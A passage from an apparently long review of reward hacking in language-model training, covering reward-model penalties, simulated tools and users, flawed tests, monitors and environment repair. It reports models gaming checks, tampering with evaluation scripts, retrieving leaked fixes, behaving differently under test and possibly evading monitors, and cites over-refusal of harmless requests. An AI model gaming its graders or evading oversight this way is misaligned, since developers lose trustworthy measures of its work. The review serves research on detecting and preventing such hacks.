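4. They retrain the model with a new reward, where η sets the strength of the penalty:

new reward = clean part − η × hacking part

In the results below, the gold score and the gap between the proxy and gold scores come from a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests in a separate experiment on excessive caution.

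| Method | Gold score | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| IR³, hacking part removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| IR³, hacking part penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The model refused 91.2% of harmful requests with the penalty, compared with 89.8% before, so the penalty did not make it less safe. Penalizing the hacking part worked better than just removing it. One likely reason is that the retraining also includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the earlier version that hacked, so a penalty on hacking is needed to move it away from that behavior.

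Beigi and colleagues' method needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of a hack, so it can't be used to search for a kind of hack nobody has seen. The corrected reward is also a learned model, and a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit errors in it too.

Another approach adds penalties as new hacks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps a list of written descriptions of hacks, and a judge model checks each answer against it. A separate prompt compares proposed additions with the list and rejects any that overlap, since the policy would otherwise lose reward several times for the same behavior.

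### Penalties on unfamiliar answers

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 penalize answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. This avoids a central weakness of ensembles, because an answer can look unfamiliar even when every reward model in the ensemble gives it the same wrong score.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers. It predicts these features well for familiar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its error can serve as a penalty:

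cautious reward = reward − λ × ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖²

They tested this with best-of-n, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, but also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing among 512 samples.

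| Rule for choosing an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. But on GSM8K, nearly all the improvement came from choosing typical answers, and on the other two the reward model made the results worse. A stronger reward model might have contributed more.

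In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so some of the penalty's benefit may come from rejecting badly formatted answers. That would not help against a well-formatted hack.

Best-of-n does not change the policy, so this experiment does not test whether reinforcement learning could teach a policy to give answers that look familiar but are wrong. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty during reinforcement learning. The penalty measures how far an answer's features in the reward model are from those of the starting policy's answers, with more weight on differences in directions where the starting policy's answers vary little.

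*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each reward and calibrates the estimates against data. It then adjusts each answer's influence on training according to how reliable its reward is. On three datasets, it reports less reward hacking than standard training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward for two kinds of uncertainty, disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among human raters.

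These results make uncertainty penalties look more promising than the early ensemble results did, but several of the new methods treat the starting policy's ordinary answers as trustworthy. If that policy already pads its answers, these methods are unlikely to penalize padding.

### What each penalty needs to know

| Penalty | What developers need in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reward models | Neither a known flaw nor a trusted policy | Errors that all the reward models share |
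| KL or chi-squared divergence | A trusted policy | Hacks that the trusted policy already uses |
| Length penalty or ODIN | The flawed feature | Every other flaw |
| IR³ | Examples of the hack, and the model from before training | Hacks unlike the examples |
| Unfamiliar features | Ordinary answers from a policy | Hacks that look ordinary |

These penalties miss different errors, so combining them can help, as when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty to their ensembles. A developer who notices that a model trained with an ensemble writes too many lists can also add a penalty for lists.

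Every penalty that subtracts from the reward also needs a weight, which is as hard to choose here as it was for MOPO. Coste and colleagues chose their weights using the gold score, and Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the weight with the best true reward. Real training has no gold model, so weights can't be chosen this way.

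## Simulated tools, websites and users in language-model training

A reward model stands in for human judgment, which is hard to measure. Language-model environments also imitate more concrete things, such as a search engine, a booking system or a customer. These imitations have a literal reality gap, which developers can measure by running the same policy on the imitation and the original and comparing the results.

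### Why developers replace live systems

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy as reasons not to train on live systems. It adds that real situations can't be reproduced, which makes mistakes serious. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task, but a real shop can't cancel the same order repeatedly.

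Live systems are also slow. In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by finding and watching online videos. In 30 trial searches, the live video site took about 13 seconds per successful search and failed 27% of the time. The local copy they built, with 43,751 stored videos, answered in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and never failed. It returns the same kinds of information as the live site, and its made-up video addresses have the usual format.

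Building such a copy for every tool takes a lot of work, so some developers have a language model play the environment instead. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, did this with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Their method, Simia, works as follows:

1. The policy calls a tool.
2. o4-mini receives the tool's description, the conversation so far and one sample session, and writes a plausible output or error message.
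3. The policy continues until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
4. o4-mini reads the whole session and gives a reward of 1 if it judges the task complete, and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a policy requests a customer profile that doesn't exist. o4-mini takes some details from a booking mentioned earlier and makes up the rest, including a date of birth and the address "123 Main St". In Jakobi's terms, the made-up details are implementation aspects. They differ somewhat between sessions because o4-mini samples its answers at random, so the method includes a little unplanned randomization.

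### How accurate the stand-ins are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict what a tool does. The researchers collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, a model received the complete current data and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's message and every change to the data. The researchers ran the code to get the right answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning.

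| Tool calls | Resulting data exactly right (range over the models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing should change | 99–100% |
| One change | 36–72% |
| Five changes | At most 4% |
| All 400 calls | 32.5–42.3% |

The pattern of the changes matters as well as their number. Some calls with seven changes were easier because the changes all followed one pattern. The scoring is also strict, counting a prediction as wrong if a single timestamp is off, even though the model has no access to the clock time and the policy may never use it. However, the models in this test had the source code and the current data, while o4-mini in Simia had neither.

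Some errors in a simulated tool's data are not visible to the policy. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models often got the data wrong, and in 50 to 64% of those cases their message to the policy was still exactly right. For example, a simulated booking tool might correctly report that a flight is booked but fail to reduce the number of free seats. A policy could then sell the same seat twice and earn a reward for it. The study did not train policies on such errors, so it does not show whether policies would learn to exploit them.

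Simulators can be much more accurate in simple settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, cites a study in which trained models predicted the next state of structured text games with about 99% accuracy. But if errors are independent, a simulator with 99% accuracy per step has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error.

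A simulator can also be accurate overall but wrong about the details that matter. The survey describes predicted web pages that match the real page almost word for word but omit the one product the policy is looking for. Dann and colleagues made the same objection to average accuracy in simulators for control tasks.

### When simulated training beats real training

Despite these errors, Li, Inan and colleagues got better results from simulated training than from real training on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving programs such as calendars and email. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on example sessions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that need one program, and tested it on tasks that need two or three.

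| Training | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Plus reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The differences are small. If the test set had 51 two-program tasks, as the published percentages suggest, the model trained in simulation solved two more of them than the model trained in the real environment.

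Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the simulation's better error messages. The real environment returns a short, fixed message when an action fails. In one case, o4-mini instead explained that a planned event overlapped with a lunch break, which helped the policy correct its mistake. This inaccuracy in the simulation made the task easier to learn, and the policy could still do the task without the extra help.

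Since o4-mini also assigned the reward, the policy could have learned to get high rewards from o4-mini without finishing the task. The improved benchmark scores suggest that this was not a large problem. But reinforcement learning lasted only 64 steps, and longer training would give a policy more time to learn this behavior.

The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues uses the term *hallucination drift* for a common problem in longer training. As the policy explores situations the simulator was not trained on, the simulator's answers move further from anything a real system would return. Ha and Schmidhuber gave the same explanation for the errors in their learned version of Doom.

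To limit drift, developers can store the environment's data in a real database, so that each tool call becomes a query with a definite result. They can also restrict the simulator's output, for instance to page code that a browser displays, or keep training the simulator along with the policy. The survey still describes drift as an open problem for simulators that write free text.

### Randomizing tools and their errors

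Domain randomization could help with policies that lack *robustness*, meaning that they fail when conditions change, and with policies that exploit the simulator. Most tests with language models so far concern robustness.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with 199 tasks in which a model has to call the right tool with the right inputs. It alters these tasks in 22 ways, based on problems reported in real agent software or in earlier studies. The alterations fall into the same four groups that Liu, Chen and colleagues used to divide the reality gap for language-model agents. The table shows typical results for 21 models.

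| What changes | Example | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model reads | Typing errors in the user's request | Under 5 |
| The available tools | A second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs | Mostly 10 to 20 |
| Information about the tools | A wrong tool with "Fast" in its name | About 40 |
| The tool's response | The first call times out | About 30 |

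The paper classifies the third group as changes to the "reward", but the term here refers to the advertised cost and speed of each tool. None of the 22 alterations changes how the task is graded, so the benchmark measures robustness, not reward hacking.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, the model with 8 billion parameters lost 43 points when given misleading tool information, and the one with 32 billion lost 51. Apart from o4-mini, all the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's strongest models.

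The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 altered tasks. These tasks used 16 of the 22 alterations, leaving out all six runtime errors, such as timeouts. The researchers trained a comparison model the same way on unaltered tasks. The accuracies below follow from the published losses.

| Test | Before this training | Trained on unaltered tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
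|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Misleading tool information | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Compared with training on unaltered tasks, randomization reduced the performance loss from misleading information by about 27%. It also reduced the loss from runtime errors by about 27%, although the randomized training had not included such errors. It did not lower accuracy on unaltered tasks.

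The result for runtime errors is less impressive when compared with the model before training. Ordinary training made the model worse at handling these errors, with accuracy falling from 37.1% to 32.3%. Randomized training avoided this decline, but runtime errors still lowered accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 23.7 before training. Most of the 27% difference therefore comes from avoiding the harm done by ordinary training.

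This decline is not a clear case of exploitation. No tool ever failed during ordinary training, so the model earned no extra reward for giving up after an error, but it also wasn't taught to try again. Similarly, training at the lowest temperature did not teach the Doom controller to dodge.

Randomized training mainly made the model more persistent. In tests with runtime errors, it gave up without calling a tool again about 240 times, down from 380, but made about 462 wrong calls, up from 428. The researchers suggest including runtime errors in training and rewarding successful retries so that models learn to recover.

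A further experiment shows how much it matters that developers know which flaws to vary. Training that varied only the text and the available tools raised accuracy with misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. An equally large training set that also included misleading information raised accuracy to 30.3%, so varying only the other features gave a little over a third of that improvement.

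Another method adds irrelevant text to what the model reads. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one text environment at a time and tested it in others. In half of the training episodes, they added details such as the color of a wall. The table covers models that had first learned from example sessions, and shows each model's average success in the three environments it was not trained in.

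| Training environment | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| Online shopping | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Adding irrelevant text helped in all three cases, but every model still did slightly or clearly worse in other environments than before training. Here too, randomization reduced the harm from narrow training but did not produce a more general skill. Training on an abstract box-pushing puzzle preserved performance in other environments better than training on realistic household tasks, so realism was not decisive either.

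### Randomizing search results

VideoResearchAgent comes closer to testing exploitation. In a fixed local copy of a video site, the right video may repeatedly appear at the top of the results. A policy can learn to accept the first result without checking it, which works less well on the live web.

Zhou, Li and colleagues therefore changed the search results during training. Each search is easy with a probability of 55%, medium with 35% and hard with 10%. These levels determine where the right video appears:

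| Position of the right video | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Middle of the list | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Near the bottom | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Missing | 0% | 2% | 12% |

The medium and hard levels also add misleading videos, distort titles and descriptions, and sometimes return no results at all.

With these settings, the right video comes first in 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 75% of searches, so always trusting the first result would often work. But a policy that checks the whole list can find the right video about 98% of the time, and the reward does not penalize the extra steps. The advantage of checking grows when a question requires several videos. If it requires three, trusting the first result each time succeeds in only 0.75³ = 42% of cases.

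The program draws a new difficulty level for every search, whereas robot simulators usually keep the same settings for a whole episode. A policy therefore can't use earlier searches to predict whether the next one will be reliable. It might be able to use the distorted titles, because they appear only at the medium and hard levels. It could learn to check the results when titles look odd and trust the first result when they look normal. This would work in training but not on the live web, where a result with a normal title can still be unreliable. The published accuracy scores can't show whether the policy learned this.

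The trained model had 4 billion parameters. On 210 questions that required searching the live web, its accuracy was 30.00% at the start and 36.67% (77 correct answers) after learning from example sessions. Reinforcement learning with randomized results then raised it to 40.48% (85 correct answers). This increase reflects both reinforcement learning and randomization, so it does not show how much randomization alone helped.

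To separate the two, the researchers also trained a model with fixed search results and tested both methods on 63 of the questions, again on the live web. Both methods raised scores in the simulator. Live accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points per 10 training steps with fixed results and by 0.39 points with randomized results.

We would expect this pattern if fixed results encouraged exploitation and randomization reduced it, but the evidence is weak. Over the 70 steps, the two trends differ by only about 2.4 points, and one question is worth 1.6 points. The live score with fixed results also stayed flat instead of falling, so the policy may have learned skills that only help in the simulator.

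### Simulated users

Many agents have to talk to a user during a task, and developers usually have another language model play that user. Real people are harder to imitate than software because they are often vague and have preferences they never mention.

The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues describes a test of this gap by Naous and colleagues, who used 384,000 real conversations between people and AI assistants to train a model to play the user. Agents succeeded much less often with this simulated user than with GPT-4o in the same role. A model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to be too cooperative when it plays a user, so tests with such users overestimate agents' abilities.

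The comparison is between two simulated users, so it gives only indirect evidence about real people. It shows that the agents relied on a cooperative user, but not that training had taught them to take advantage of one. Exploitation is more likely if the simulated user's approval also determines the reward, because a policy can then earn reward by persuading an agreeable user to accept a poor result.

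Developers can also vary the simulated users. The survey describes a project that rewrote precise requests as vague ones and rewarded the agent for handling them well. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to. This made it more robust, much as training on surfaces with different friction does for a robot.

Simulated users also make it harder to measure the reality gap. Li, Inan and colleagues tested Simia on a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, but did not compare training in simulated and real environments there, because even the benchmark's "real" environment needs a language model to play the customer. According to the survey, researchers often judge simulated users with other language models, so a better score may only show that the two models agree. Comparisons with real people are still rare.

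### Whether a model can recognize a simulation

A policy that can distinguish a simulation from real use can learn a trick that it uses only in the simulation. Its behavior there is then a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. A simulator can contain many clues, such as search results that always load or customers who all live on Main Street.

If a model's outputs during tests often mention that the situation might be a test, that may be a warning sign. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results overstate how well it will behave in real use.

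Measuring how well a model recognizes tests requires knowing how often it suspects a test during real use, as well as during tests. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would be right in every test, even though it could not tell tests from real use.

A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a simulated one. Suppose developers tell a model that it is in a simulated security test, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the model ignores evidence that its surroundings are real, it could break into a real company's computers.

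A correct warning that a target is real might not prevent this, because simulated tasks can also describe their targets as real. A model trained on many such tasks may give the warning little weight.

If a policy learns that actions in a simulation have no real consequences, domain randomization will not correct that lesson. Developers can vary the tools, search results and users in every episode, but every version is still a simulation, so the lesson holds in all of them. If the policy later mistakes a real system for a simulated one, it may act on that lesson and cause real damage.

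## Flawed tests and graders in language-model training

A simulated search engine with unrealistic results can mislead a policy, but the policy still has to finish the task to earn a reward. Flaws in tests and graders affect the reward more directly, because the test result is the reward. They are also hard to notice, because training looks successful to a developer who watches only the score.

### Four kinds of flaw

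The simplest flaw is too few tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a deliberately simple example from RLVR, which is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check sets the reward. A language model receives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the right answer has 12 digits. The checker compares only the last two. A model that works out the last pair and makes up the rest gets the same reward as one that solves the whole task. Ordinary test suites have less obvious gaps of the same kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept the same wrong programs every time.

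A second flaw is leaving the answer where the model can read it. Many coding tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The developer restores the project to its state before the fix and rewards the model if its own fix passes hidden tests. But the project's change history, stored in Git, can still contain the original fix, and so can the internet. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on its models of that name, describes a model that was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and installed a newer release to read its code.

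Sometimes the model can edit the test. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and it can write to both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. It can find a correct expression, but it can also change the target to something easier or make the check always pass.

Model graders also have biases. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a grader that looked at code and screenshots to train models to build web pages. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen with a grader that judged recordings of the page in use in a live browser. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied graders that check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. Policies exploited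 graders that gave credit for partly meeting a criterion, implying a required point without stating it, or covering a loosely related topic.

### Hacking rates in 2025 and 2026

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the hacking rate was 80%. The rate stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added to the prompt, and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. These rates come from particular difficult tasks. In a study of real coding sessions, also in Rogero's overview, nearly 2% of sessions contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight.

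Some hacks replace work the model could have done honestly. In *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains*, Jain (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, by the coding-tool maker Cursor. In 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

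If the audit's 63% applies to the whole benchmark, the model retrieved fixes for about 55% of the tasks (0.63 × 87.1). Closing the leaks lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without them. Under the definition of reliance used for robots, its success relied on the leak in about a quarter of the cases where it used one. The other cases still matter for training, because rewarding a retrieved fix teaches the model to look for one.

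The Qwen Team measured how often different shortcuts still occurred in training after it had cleaned up its environments:

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
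| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two behaviors had above-average pass rates. The team concludes that its cleanup made the other shortcuts less rewarding. That is plausible, but models may try shortcuts mostly on tasks they find hard, which would lower the pass rate even if the shortcuts helped.

Models also keep looking for leaks after developers close them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. The models could not reach the internet or change any files, and the project history contained no later versions. Nearly all the models still searched for the answer, first in the project's history, then in Git's internal storage, and finally across the whole disk. No model did this on two of the easier tasks. Gui believes the models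 learned to do this in training environments with leaks, which fits the pattern but is hard to confirm without access to their training.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged command came in a task that called for inspecting the installed software. In Cursor's audit, which used different tasks, tools and settings, the same model retrieved most of its successful fixes. A model's hacking rate therefore applies to a particular environment and may be a poor predictor of its behavior elsewhere.

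### Fresh and hidden tests

Domain randomization suggests drawing new tests for every attempt. Suppose a shortcut passes a random test half the time. If the reward requires passing ten independent tests, the shortcut earns it with probability

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

A policy that honestly solves 5% of the tasks would then earn about 50 times as much from honest work as from the shortcut. But if the reward is the share of tests passed, the shortcut still earns an average of 0.5 however many tests there are. The advantage of honest work also depends on the tests being independent, because ten tests that all miss the same error give no more protection than one.

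A model that overwrites the checker passes all ten tests, and would still pass if more were added. A model that retrieves the existing fix also passes, because that fix is correct. New tests can therefore help when the old ones cover too little, but not when the model can edit the checker or read the answer.

Adding tests may also affect what a model learns less than one would expect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training on the original MBPP tests with training on a larger set, using the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. The models differed by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems, and the researchers could rule out a disadvantage of more than 0.75 points from the weaker tests. Yet the weaker tests had rewarded real bugs, as an audit found that 47.57% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were genuinely wrong.

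The likely explanation is that the model had not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Models wrote the same wrong programs before training, and the share of such programs did not grow. This resembles the distinction in Doom between a controller that searches for a trick and one that scores well without needing one. Longer training or a stronger model could give a different result. The larger test set was also fixed, so the experiment shows the effect of better coverage but not of randomization.

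### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) comes closest to directly testing randomized grading. A model reads descriptions of trains, some traveling east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The ordinary checker applies the rule to those same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can therefore pass by listing each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west."

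Their alternative checker renames every train and car before applying the rule, and leaves the colors and other properties unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. In Jakobi's terms, the names are an implementation aspect and the properties belong to the base set.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. In the first copy, a gap between the two checkers' scores appeared partway through training and kept growing, while in the second it stayed near zero. Training was otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that changing an irrelevant feature of the grading can prevent a hack.

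The model also can't limit the trick to the version where it works, as a robot policy sometimes can, because it writes its rule before the checker changes the names.

But the researchers knew exactly which feature to change. A rule that listed each train's full combination of colors and lengths would pass the renaming test even though it is little more than a list. The experiment also covers only one kind of puzzle, for which equivalent versions are easy to generate, whereas renaming the variables in a request for a better website would not test much.

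Opportunities to cheat matter most when the task is hard. The models that Helff and colleagues tested gave a total of 40 listed answers at the ten easiest difficulty levels and 458 at the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini gave none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. More reasoning could help a model find a real rule, but it also gives the model more time to find a way around the task.

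### Varied graders

Developers could also vary the grader from task to task, so that no single hack works on every task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. The researchers built it to study hacking, but found it harder than expected to train models to hack with reinforcement learning.

Varying the flaws may have helped, because a hack learned on one problem would often fail on another. EleutherAI instead suspects the choice of model, because its Qwen 3 models tended not to carry hacking over from one problem to the next, while the GPT-OSS models did so much more readily after training on examples. There was no comparison group trained on a single kind of flaw, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

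The MiMo team varied another part of the environment, the *harness*, which is the program that connects a model to its tools. During training with four simple harnesses, the model's average success with three unfamiliar ones rose from about 50% to 66%. This is evidence of robustness, but the team did not report whether varying the harness reduced hacking.

No published experiment appears to have compared fixed and randomized graders in realistic coding tasks, with everything else equal and a trusted measure of hacking. Such an experiment would have to include hacks that work on every grader, because randomization is least likely to stop those.

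### The gap between visible and hidden tests

The transferability approach needs a measure of mismatch between a fast evaluation and a more trusted one. *SpecBench* provides one for code:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests combine several features at once but add no requirements beyond the specification. On 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system, nearly all the coding agents passed almost all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap among tasks with reference programs longer than 25,000 lines was 100 points. In one run, the agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

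More attempts at improvement did not reliably reduce the gap, and sometimes increased it. This is the selection effect from the first section, since a search that keeps the program with the best visible score tends to favor programs whose visible scores overstate their quality.

The gap can overstate or understate hacking. As Khalifa and colleagues note, honest mistakes can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Weaker models have larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which may partly reflect weaker programming. A copied fix, however, passes both sets and has a gap of zero, although the model did none of the intended work. This limits how well hidden tests can detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to detection in their benchmark, whereas an AI judge that reviewed the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases.

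*SpecBench* uses the gap to evaluate agents, not to train them. A version of the transferability approach could run the hidden tests on a few programs, train a model to predict the gap for the rest, and subtract the predicted gap from the reward. No published experiment appears to do this with hidden tests or expert reviews.

### A monitor that learns from reviews

The Qwen Team's method is close to the transferability approach, though the team doesn't describe it that way. Tests score every attempt, and a monitor checks each attempt's commands and file accesses against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. A match reduces the reward. Periodically, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent attempts more closely, favoring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If a new shortcut keeps appearing, the team adds it to the list.

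The detailed review serves the same purpose as the robot trial, and the list of patterns extends its findings to unreviewed attempts. Because the reviews continue during training, they can cover new behavior that the policy develops. Mouret and colleagues tested gaits throughout the search for a similar reason.

The table gives the average results on three benchmarks of software repairs:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
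|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated. Passes without a detected shortcut rose by 20 points, which suggests that the model did more of the work itself instead of just failing where it used to cheat.

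However, the monitor that set the penalty also counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed was counted as an honest pass. Penalizing detected hacks can teach a model to avoid detection rather than stop hacking, so an independent check would be more convincing than the monitor's own count. The slow evaluation here is also done by another AI model, which is less trustworthy than watching whether a robot walks.

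### Disagreement among graders

An uncertainty penalty would deduct reward where graders disagree. Unit tests alone don't show such disagreement, because rerunning the same suite normally gives the same result. The MiMo team ran its tests eight times to remove tasks with unstable results, but rerunning tests can't reveal a wrong program that passes every time.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured hacking by comparing scores from different AI graders. They trained policies against one grader and evaluated them with a panel of three strong models from different developers. With weak training graders, the training score rose much more than the panel's score, and the exploitation grew over time. Stronger training graders reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

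The panel's graders also shared a blind spot when they all used the same list of criteria. Graders using the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. If the list omits something important, all graders that follow it can make the same mistake, however strong they are. Penalizing disagreement within the panel would not catch this, but comparing graders with and without the list might.

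So far, developers have mostly used disagreement to repair tasks. The MiMo team compares repeated judgments, and judgments from different models, to find ambiguous criteria. The Qwen Team has an AI judge vote several times on whether a task's tests match its instructions. Increasing the votes from three to five raised the judge's score, which combines missed problems and false alarms, from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but giving the judge examples and the correct solution raised it to 81.2. Repeated votes reduce random errors, but additional information can also correct errors that the votes share.

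Penalties for disagreement have reduced over-optimization of learned reward models, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on coding graders. They would not help when the policy overwrites the only checker, because there is no other checker to disagree with it.

### Repairing the environment before training

Developers can look for flaws and remove them instead of making a policy cautious about them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by *fuzzing* checkers, or running many unusual inputs through them to see whether they accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that a lightweight audit before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

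The MiMo team used a more elaborate procedure:

1. Remove later project history, build logs, cached files and other places where the solution may remain, and isolate the environment from the network.
2. Let a dedicated hack-finding agent search for leaks and exploitable weaknesses, starting from examples seen in earlier training.
3. Repair what it finds and run it again.
4. Stop when it can no longer hack any environment.
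5. Review the policy's attempts during training and repair the environments again if new hacks appear.

The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that the existing cleanup had missed. After each of several rounds of repairs, the next round found more weaknesses. This procedure addresses Jakobi's hardest problem, noticing an implementation aspect that nobody put there on purpose. The agent searches the environment much as the policy later will, rather than reading through it for mistakes as a human designer does.

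The team also looked for errors in the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged the attempts against the written specification. A program that passed the tests but failed the audit suggested the tests were incomplete, and the reverse suggested they were too strict. This disparity measure resembles the one for robot gaits, but the team used it to improve the tests, whereas Mouret and colleagues left the simulator unchanged.

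During training, a grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and the share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been several hundred confirmed hacks per step. The 2% figure also excludes hacks that the reviews missed. The report gives no result for the same training without the repairs.

Some evidence suggests that the repairs did not solve the whole problem. The smaller MiMo-V2.6 model was among those that searched for leaked answers in Gui's sealed environment, in at least four of the 20 tasks. Gui also cites a post by the evaluation company Vals.ai titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If those are the tasks that the team trained on, the hack-finding agent missed many leaks. Even when the agent finds no hack in a task, one may still exist, and a policy trained for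 much longer may find it.

### Penalties, clean examples and inoculation

Khalifa and colleagues compared several countermeasures that need fewer resources in Countdown-Code. They could measure hacking exactly because a program can check whether the model's expression reaches the original target.

The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the editable test, and about 1.2% of these cheated. That small share was enough to make one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheat in 96% of cases after reinforcement learning.

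The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, the share of this model's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The model also switched from overwriting the checker to copying answers from the visible tests.

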